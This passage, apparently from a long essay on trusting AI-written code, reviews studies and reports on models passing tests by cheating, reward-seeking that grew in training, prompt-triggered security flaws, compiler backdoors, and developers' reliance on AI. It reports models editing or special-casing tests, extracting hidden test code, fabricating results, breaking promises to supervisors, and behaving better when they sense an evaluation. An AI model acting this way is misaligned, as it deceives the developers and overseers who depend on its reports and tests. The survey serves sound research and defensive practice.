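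The same problem can arise when a developer has an agent revise its code until the tests pass. If the model has learned to special-case test inputs, the tests it can see detect a smaller share of faulty programs, and a larger share of the programs that pass may be faulty.

### How often models exploit tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by giving models tasks whose tests no correct program could pass. The researchers took problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter, self-contained problems, and altered the tests to contradict the task description. In one problem, a function had to count certain numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer was 2, but the altered test required 3. Other versions kept the original test and added one that contradicted it.

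The models had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass was a violation. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered answer.

Claude models mostly edited the test files, although the instructions forbade it. GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, used more varied methods. Some of their programs special-cased the tested input. Others returned an object that counted as equal to anything, or counted how many times the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly. A reviewer who checks only for edited tests would miss all three.

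Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a looser prompt to 1% under the strictest one, though o3's was still 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues also let the models hand a task back to a person. This reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests avoided most of that loss but didn't prevent special-casing.

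These figures don't mean that 76% of GPT-5's everyday code was dishonest, because most real tasks have a correct solution that passes the tests, and a model that finds it has no need to cheat. But real projects do contain wrong and outdated tests, and a developer would want to hear about them. Other models used as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

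### What passing tests missed in ordinary tasks

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) looked at normal tasks with valid tests. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%.

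METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes broke other code or failed to fix the bug. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which matters less here. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor could have responded to the maintainers' comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

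The study shows that test scores overstated how useful the changes were, but it doesn't show that training on tests was the reason. If it was, test scores should rise faster than approval rates from one model to the next. They did rise faster, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence. When METR counted only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, which could easily be chance.

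### Whether newer models cheat less

Newer Claude models have mostly cheated less than older ones on tests of this kind. Zhong and colleagues found lower rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 than for the older Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models improved less. *Reward Hacking*, notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's report on how it tested the model), gives later figures for impossible coding problems. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares two newer models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat.

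| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with a prompt against cheating | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Tempting environment | Claude Fable 5.1: 57% | Claude Fable 5.2: 34% |
| The same, with a line saying that it is a benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1: 53% | Claude Fable 5.2: 7% |

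Across a larger set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its sister model Mythos 5.1 also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

OpenAI's models haven't followed the same trend. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the length of tasks, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted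 as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledged cheating and fabricated research results in the model's system card.

In the last row of the table, one extra line in the prompt cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% but had little effect on Fable 5.1. If a model behaves better when the prompt looks like a test, a low rate in an evaluation may understate how often it cheats in use. The results come from only a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them "very tentative".

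Anthropic's own checks support this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the company's tools linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

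METR found the overt cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour and was willing to report it. METR might worry more if future models showed much less of it, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. A falling cheating rate is still good news on balance, but a developer should treat it as a measure of detected cheating.

### A tendency that grew during training

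A model might learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, or a general habit of working out what the grader (the automated process that scores its output) rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the general habit reward-seeking. It is hard to measure because the grader usually rewards what the model's developers want, and in those cases a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same thing.

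To separate the two, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite false beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. The second copy learned the reverse. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy tends towards the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

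They then applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preference grew during the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the result changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed on the other two.

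In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish the coding task only by using it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues usually compare such rates using log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a percentage near 0 or 100 has little room to move. On that scale, the gap between the two columns is about 0.7 for the early stage and 4.2 for the late stage. The late model could be more or less honest than the early one, depending on what it had learned about the grader.

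The researchers examined several other explanations for the increase, including that the later models had absorbed the documents better, and found none of them adequate. But the models they compared were intermediate versions of a single model, without the safety training that companies normally add. The effect also varies between models. The researchers tested two open models that outsiders had trained to cheat on tests. The average pull towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

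### Thompson's invisible backdoor

People can also hide a fault from checks on purpose. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to do this with a compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The trick had three steps:

1. Thompson added a rule to the source code of the C compiler. Whenever it compiled `login`, the program that checks passwords, it would insert a backdoor that let Thompson in. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have seen this rule.
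2. Thompson added a second rule. Whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it would insert both rules into the copy.
3. Thompson compiled this version, installed it, and removed both rules from the source code.

After that, the source code of both `login` and the compiler was clean. But anyone who compiled the clean compiler source with the installed compiler got another compiler with both rules. As *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"* explains, the source code would never show them. The rules were only in the compiler's executable, so reading the source carefully didn't help.

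*Trojan horses* (LeFebvre, 1985) quotes Thompson as saying that a compiler change of this kind would be called a "bug" if it were accidental, but is called a "Trojan horse" because it is deliberate. Both could produce the same faulty program. But an accidental bug may turn up anywhere, including in a test, while someone who plants a Trojan horse can choose a case that nobody is likely to test.

Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) reprints the moral of Thompson's lecture, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all software, since hardly anyone writes their own compiler and operating system. Thompson added that the same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, and even in a processor's built-in code. Under the lecture's title, he gives more practical advice, suggesting that it may be more important "to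 trust the people who wrote the software", though the xz backdoor showed that this trust can also be misplaced.

### Wheeler's reply

For two decades people generally assumed that nothing could counter this attack. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling, ACSAC 2005*, proposed a defence that uses a second, independent compiler. Call the suspect compiler A and its published source code S, and suppose that A is supposed to be what S produces when it is compiled with A itself. The check works like this:

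1. Compile S with the independent compiler. The result, B, will differ from A in its machine instructions, because the two compilers translate differently. But it should do the same job as A, since it comes from the same source code.
2. Compile S again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of S, then A and B follow the same rules and must produce identical output from S, so C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's hidden rules, nothing would cause the independent compiler to put them into B. C then lacks them too, so it differs from A.

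The check requires compilers that give the same output every time, and an independent compiler that translates S correctly and doesn't contain the same sabotage. It can't find a backdoor written in S itself, so someone still has to read the source code. By 2009, Wheeler had formally proved the method and demonstrated it on three compilers, including GCC. Someone using it needs good reason to think that the same saboteur didn't sabotage both compilers, but doesn't need to know how either one works inside or trust everyone who wrote them.

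Nobody can run the equivalent check on a commercial language model. The training data and methods are secret, and training a large model again would be very expensive. Two training runs also wouldn't normally produce identical parameters, so a difference between them wouldn't prove tampering. Unlike Thompson's victims, though, developers can read the source code a model writes before running it. A planted security hole would be visible there, though it might look just like an honest mistake.

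### Faults that depend on the prompt

Training can plant behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code normally but insert security holes when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. The usual safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, and tests without the cue would have missed it. Training documents can also change behaviour indirectly. In the study of reward-seeking, documents about coding styles changed how the models wrote code, even though the documents described only what the grader and others prefer and didn't show any AI model acting on those preferences. In both cases researchers changed their own models, so this isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with a model that developers use.

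In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a conditional fault in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of added words and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. They scored each response from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Some additions were neutral, such as "for a financial institution", while others mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese government, such as "run by the Falun Gong", according to Lawfare. None of the additions was relevant to the coding task.

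Without political trigger words in the prompt, DeepSeek's model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, according to The Hacker News (2025). CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports severe vulnerabilities in 27.2% of 250 responses when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the model refused 45% of requests related to Falun Gong, even though its reasoning contained plans for valid answers.

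The experiment doesn't show why this happened. Someone could have planted the behaviour, but it could also be a side effect of training the model to avoid political topics. With 121 sets of words, a few would also give bad results by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when several politically sensitive topics have the same effect. The result is for one model from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer models from DeepSeek or anyone else. Even with the Tibet prompt, nearly three quarters of the responses had no severe vulnerability.

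The pattern matters more to a developer than its cause. A company in Tibet that chose the model for its security score on neutral prompts would have underestimated how many vulnerabilities its code would have. Its own tests might not have revealed the mistake, since ordinary tests tend to miss security holes.

### Using a model's history without looking inside it

In these cases, the generator's history affects how strongly a passed test indicates that the code is correct. Suppose two functions pass the same 20 tests. One comes from an agent that never saw the tests, and the other from an agent that could read them and kept revising until all 20 passed. The results are better evidence that the first function is correct, because the second could have passed by special-casing all 20 inputs. Similarly, a thousand secure programs written for neutral prompts are weak evidence that the model will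 write secure code when a prompt contains a cue.

Developers can act on such facts without knowing the network's internals. A team that knows its model was trained to pass tests can keep some tests where the agent can't read them, make the others read-only, and let the agent report a task as impossible. Reviewers can look for values in the code that match the test data. To guard against faults that depend on the prompt, the team can evaluate the model with prompts from the team's real work, including the names of clients and places. It can also have a model from another company write the same security-critical function and compare the two versions, an approach similar to Wheeler's method. Both models may still make the same unintended mistake, but they are less likely to contain the same planted fault.

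Inspecting a model's internals might not have revealed any of these faults. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, but CrowdStrike found the pattern by comparing the model's outputs. Being able to explain every layer of the network would not have given an engineer any particular reason to try the word "Tibet", but knowing that the model came from a company subject to Chinese censorship might well have.

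Inspecting a model's internals sometimes helps the company that trains it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In a later model, Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. A company can learn about a general tendency from such findings, but a developer can't use them to identify which function is faulty. Developers who use a hosted model also can't run these checks, because they don't have its parameters.

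A model's training history is often secret, so a developer may not know which tests or graders it was trained on. A team can still hide some of its own tests from the agent. This catches code written to fit the visible tests, but it misses a fault that depends on a cue missing from both sets of tests.

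## Whether developers who know more about models rely on them better

Chacón Sartori claims that developers need to be aware of how models work, which implies that those who are will make better decisions about code. Researchers can test this by comparing people who know more about models with people who know less. Few have done so with programmers, and much of the evidence is therefore indirect.

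### What counts as good reliance

A developer relies well on a model if they accept its correct code, reject its faulty code, and are about as confident in each piece as the results justify. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, similarly describes the goal as accepting useful suggestions and questioning uncertain ones.

Suppose a model writes 100 functions, of which 80 are correct and 20 are faulty, and three developers decide which ones to use.

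| Developer | Correct functions accepted | Faulty functions rejected | Faulty share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 20% |
| Accepts half at random | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 20% |
| Checks carefully | 76 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 6% |

The second developer trusts the model much less than the first, but the code they accept is just as likely to be faulty. Teaching developers only to be more suspicious could therefore lead them to reject good code without making the code they accept any safer.

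Studies that measure only trust can't detect this problem. Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, reviewed 18 papers on trust in language models for software engineering and found that few defined trust and that there was no standard way to measure it. Some studies ask people only what they think they would do, as Chakraborty, Mittermaier and Michael (2026) did in *The Case for Vibe Modeling* when they asked 17 students about hypothetical projects. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) improved on this by checking whether the code programmers submitted used the AI's suggestions, although adopting a suggestion is good reliance only if the suggestion was right.

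Researchers also need two measures of confidence. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If 80 of 100 functions are correct, a developer who rates each one "80% likely to be correct" is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which 20 to fix. Researchers therefore also check whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

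### Teaching people how models work

In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 120 beginning students write prompts for programming problems. The students struggled even when the problems were at their level and software told them whether the generated code was correct. This might suggest that beginners have trouble with models because they don't know how models work.

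In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti and colleagues (2024) examined whether this was because the students lacked the right technical terms or because they did not realise how much information a model needs. The evidence favoured the second. Correcting the terms made little difference, while the information in a prompt predicted whether it would work, and students often got stuck making trivial edits. In the bill-splitting example, changing "list" to "array" would not help, but stating that the shares must add up to the total would. The students needed to know what to tell the model, which someone can learn without studying its internal workings.

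The difficulty persisted with later models. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) gave 37 students access to ChatGPT for an exercise that it couldn't solve directly. Many kept submitting wrong generated code and asking for a fix instead of using the chatbot to understand the mistake. Today's agents would probably solve the exercise, but people can fall into the same cycle with harder tasks.

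*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on teaching programmers how the model works. It studied students who used GitHub Copilot, first for an hour and then for ten days. Students said that three things helped raise their trust in Copilot: learning some basics of natural language processing, the field that language models belong to; seeing Copilot give correct answers; and understanding how it uses the surrounding code. Shah recommends teaching these basics, along with debugging and testing. But the study measured trust, and higher trust is an improvement only for students who had trusted Copilot too little. The students also learned several things at once, so their own account is the only evidence that the basics mattered.

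*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) provides some evidence from outside programming that teaching helps. After a workshop on AI literacy, students managed their use of a model better during a science task. How much they said they knew about AI predicted neither their behaviour nor their results. A workshop can teach useful habits, such as questioning an answer, without teaching much about how models work, so the result doesn't show which part of the teaching helped.

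A larger study, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), found that people with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and less accurate in judging their own performance. It had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by four points. A second study with 452 people gave the same results.

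The study, later published as *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, because participants rated their own AI literacy. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, found that such ratings do not closely match objective test results. Someone who is generally confident may overrate both their knowledge of AI and their score on a logic test. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who say they understand AI are good judges of its answers.

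People who use AI are also not always overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people estimated how many of six test questions they had answered correctly. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions on average, and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The differences between the conditions were not statistically significant. The study also measured how often people were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, where chance would give 0.5. The average was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, and this difference was not significant either.

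### What experience with AI tools teaches

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR that is the best-known evidence against the idea that developers learn a model's strengths and weaknesses simply by using it. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

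The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial they thought it had cut it by 20%, when it had in fact increased it by 19%. The researchers also asked experts to predict the result. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the averages correspond to these times:

| Source | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 37 minutes |
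| Developers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

The machine learning experts probably knew far more about how models work than the economists did, but their forecasts were just as wrong, and both groups did worse than the developers. This is a reason to doubt that knowing how a model works helps people predict how useful a tool will be. But the experts didn't have to decide whether any particular piece of code was right, so their forecasts don't test reliance.

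The developers knew their own work and misjudged only how AI would affect their speed. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Experience with the tool made no obvious difference either. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before saw a similar slowdown, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. But with so few developers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

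A developer can misjudge how AI affects their speed and still judge its code well. The developers in the trial accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to it. The quality of their finished work was similar with and without AI. So they may have been good at rejecting faulty code while failing to notice how much time that took.

METR's later results suggest that AI now speeds developers up, but they are hard to interpret. From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had been in the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers the data unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those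 surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than measured.

These data are weak evidence that developers know where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% over all tasks, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. They made these predictions before the coin flip, so the result can't have influenced them. Developers who can pick out such tasks have at least a rough idea of what the tool is good at, even if they misjudge the size of its effect.

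In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, and people who used AI more, or had used it longer, reported larger gains in the value of their work. Practice may make people better at using AI, but those who benefit most also have the most reason to use it. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

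METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the first trial, though they may also do different work from other respondents. If METR's explanation is right, the useful knowledge was about how people misjudge AI's help, not about models.

Experience also goes out of date. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight. Expectations based on the older model would therefore have been too low.

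### Marking the doubtful parts of the code

A tool could point out which parts of a particular program are likely to be wrong, instead of teaching developers about models in general. It could base these warnings on the model's probabilities, since a token to which the model assigned a low probability might seem more likely to be a mistake.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers at a large technology company, 16 of whom had never used an AI code completion tool. Each programmer worked on three short Python problems, with up to ten minutes per problem, starting from a faulty solution by OpenAI's Codex. One solution had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens that Codex had given a probability below 0.694, and the third had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find these last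 tokens, the researchers had given the same solutions to nine other people, six per problem, and marked every token that at least four of the six had edited.

| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens people had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

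Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones, but the edit-based highlights' advantage over no highlights was only borderline significant. The probability-based highlights had no measurable benefit, and the differences in tests passed could have been due to chance.

The highlights based on the model's probabilities correspond roughly to knowledge of the mechanism, and those based on people's edits to knowledge of the error profile. A model's probabilities are part of how it computes its output, but a low probability often means only that there were several good ways to continue. For example, when a model names a new variable, `total`, `amount` and `bill` may all be suitable, so each gets a fairly low probability. In the experiment, the probability-based highlights often fell on correct words such as `class` and `return` and missed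 obvious errors. The edits showed where people had needed to change the code.

The comparison favored the edit-based highlights, because the researchers had made them from other people's corrections of the same three programs. A real tool would have to predict the errors in a program that nobody had corrected yet. Even so, in one problem these highlights marked only an unnecessary "0". Deleting it made the program pass every test, but the program would still have failed on one case that the tests didn't cover. A programmer who checked only the highlighted part would have missed this.

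In 2024 Spiess and colleagues found that the probabilities from several code models were a poorly calibrated guide to whether the whole program was correct. Standard statistical corrections could improve them, but these need a record of which earlier programs were correct. The probabilities therefore become much more useful to a developer once somebody has measured the model's errors.

### Confidence in insecure code

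Security flaws are easy to miss, which makes it hard to know when to rely on generated code. Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant based on Codex. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. Among them, people who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities. This is a correlation, and more skilled programmers may have been both more likely to use the assistant this way and better at avoiding vulnerabilities.

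In another experiment from 2023, *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C. Students with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. The two results can both be right, since the tasks were different, and neither measures how well people judge code from current agents. In 2026, Melo still cited Perry and colleagues' finding as evidence of over-trust. The finding is a reasonable warning, but the size of the effect will have changed along with the models.

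A newer study outside programming found a much larger rise in confidence. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to AI advice lowered people's accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised their confidence from 30% to 76%. The share willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. Accuracy could fall that far only if much of the advice was wrong, so the figures don't represent ordinary use of a good model, but they do show how easily people can assume an answer is good because they have one.

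### Which knowledge predicts good results

None of these studies directly compares knowledge of how a model works, knowledge of the errors it tends to make, and programming skill, so any ranking is tentative. The case that knowing how a model works helps developers rely on it better is the weakest. Shah's students said learning this raised their trust, but nobody showed that they made better decisions. The machine learning experts' forecasts and the probability-based highlights are also evidence against it, though neither shows whether a good course on language models would help a working developer.

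There is somewhat better evidence that it helps developers to know where a model tends to make errors. Programmers worked faster when they could see where others had found errors, and the developers in METR's study seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would shorten. Developers can also use this knowledge to decide where to look for errors, which they can't do with general suspicion alone.

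Skill probably matters most for recognising a fault once someone is looking at it, but the kind of skill matters too. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, people who seemed to understand the problem did much better than novices, while having a software job made only a small difference. This fits Lucchetti and colleagues' finding about the information in prompts, since a person has to understand a problem to describe it fully. METR's developers misjudged their own speed despite years of programming experience. Most developers would therefore probably gain more from an afternoon studying a model's recent mistakes on their own kind of work than from one studying how it computes tokens.

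To test that advice, a better experiment would measure the programming skill of about 150 developers and then assign each one at random to one of three lessons of equal length. The first would explain how language models work and how companies train them. The second would present the measured failures of one current model without explaining their causes. The third would cover an unrelated programming topic, to control for the effect of taking any lesson.

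Each developer would then review 40 changes by that model in a codebase they had been given time to learn. Half the changes would be faulty, but all 40 would pass the visible tests. The developers could read and run the code before accepting or rejecting each change, and would state the probability, c, that it was correct. The researchers would count the correct changes accepted and the faulty ones rejected, and score each stated probability as (c − r)², where r is 1 if the change was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. A developer who stated 90% would get 0.01 if the change was correct and 0.81 if it was faulty.

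If a lesson raised the share of faulty changes that developers reject from 60% to 70%, a study with 50 developers in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming that each developer's decisions are only weakly correlated with each other. Researchers can't assign skill at random, so its effect would be harder to separate from the effects of other differences between developers.

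The faults should include some that the lesson on failures didn't mention, and the developers should return a few months later to review code from the model's successor. Knowing how models work is most likely to help in these two cases, because a list of known failures is incomplete and goes out of date. If the developers who had learned how models work did no better than the control group even in these cases, it would be hard to argue that developers need this knowledge.

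## Whether developers must understand the code itself

Even if developers can rely on a model without knowing how it works, they may still need to understand its code, including code that passes good checks, because people have to change programs as well as run them. A payroll program that is correct today will be wrong when the tax rules change, and somebody will then have to work out which parts to alter. The best-known argument that making such changes requires understanding the program is about forty years old.

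### Programming as building a theory

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that programmers' main product is the knowledge they build up while writing a program, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People with a theory in this sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece of code deals with, why the piece is the way it is, and how best to change it when the world changes.

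His main example is a compiler. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group B had the full source code with notes, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. But several of group B's major proposals for adding the new features ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length, and relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it ineffective.

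Naur didn't think better documentation would have helped. To change a program well, a programmer has to notice that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He held that people can't reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can write down rules for recognising a face. In his view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running usefully for years, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from the documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard such a program and solve the problem afresh.

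Naur's examples, which come from his own experience and that of people he knew, show that a motivated group with good documents missed things that the program's authors saw immediately, but not that nobody could have worked them out from the code. Developers have long inherited programs from people who had left, and have often kept them running. *Holding A Theory*, a reply to Naur by codepoetics, argues that the program itself passes on part of the theory, and that language models are "rather inhumanly good" at following the traces of it in a codebase, although they lack the theory themselves.

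### Debts of understanding

When a model writes the code, developers may never have had a theory of the program to lose. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students building a software product at the speed that AI now allows. In week eight they got stuck because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. They blamed technical debt, the programmers' term for messy code that makes later work harder. But no one on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions, or how the parts were supposed to work together.

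Storey uses "cognitive debt" for the loss of a team's shared understanding and "intent debt" for the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons. Nobody has to understand a whole system, but the team needs enough understanding between them to change it safely. Developers who write code by hand, even bad code, learn something about it because they have to think about what it should do, but they may accept a model's code without that thinking. Storey's warning signs include developers who are afraid to touch the code and changes that have surprising results.

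*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding they need for current or future work. The definition is useful because it ties the debt to what the team will have to do. A script that nobody will ever change creates hardly any debt, however little its owner understands it.

*Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) defines its title term as the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. The debt can grow because newcomers who delegate their work never form a theory of how the system works, or because experienced engineers' theories go out of date. To illustrate the second problem, Ginac imagines an engineer who built the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Each payment has a key, so that the service can recognise a repeated attempt and charge the customer only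 once. Over six months, a model reworks this code. The engineer approves every change and every test passes, but one change moves the point at which the program creates the key, so each retry now gets a new one. When customers complain that they paid twice, the engineer's outdated knowledge leads them to look first at the duplicate check, which is working correctly.

The same thing could happen if a colleague had made the changes, so part of the problem is the speed of change rather than who makes it. Ginac presents the idea as a framework that nobody has yet validated. It makes the testable prediction that, among otherwise similar organisations, those that rely more on AI will take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures, but not longer to notice them.

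### Why reviewers may overrate their grasp

Ginac's engineer had reviewed everything, which suggests that review doesn't always keep an engineer's understanding of the code up to date. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, explains that programmers who work by hand on code they don't understand usually fail, so the work itself tests their understanding. A model's change arrives finished and has already passed the tests. Nothing then forces reviewers to find out whether they understand it, so they have to judge that themselves.

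People judge their own understanding badly, according to Spinellis. In one psychological study, students thought they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they could. Models also write code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, and people tend to check the output of automated systems less than they should. Spinellis draws these points from general psychology and didn't test any reviewers, so they give reason to expect a problem but don't show how large it is.

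### The case for leaving some code unread

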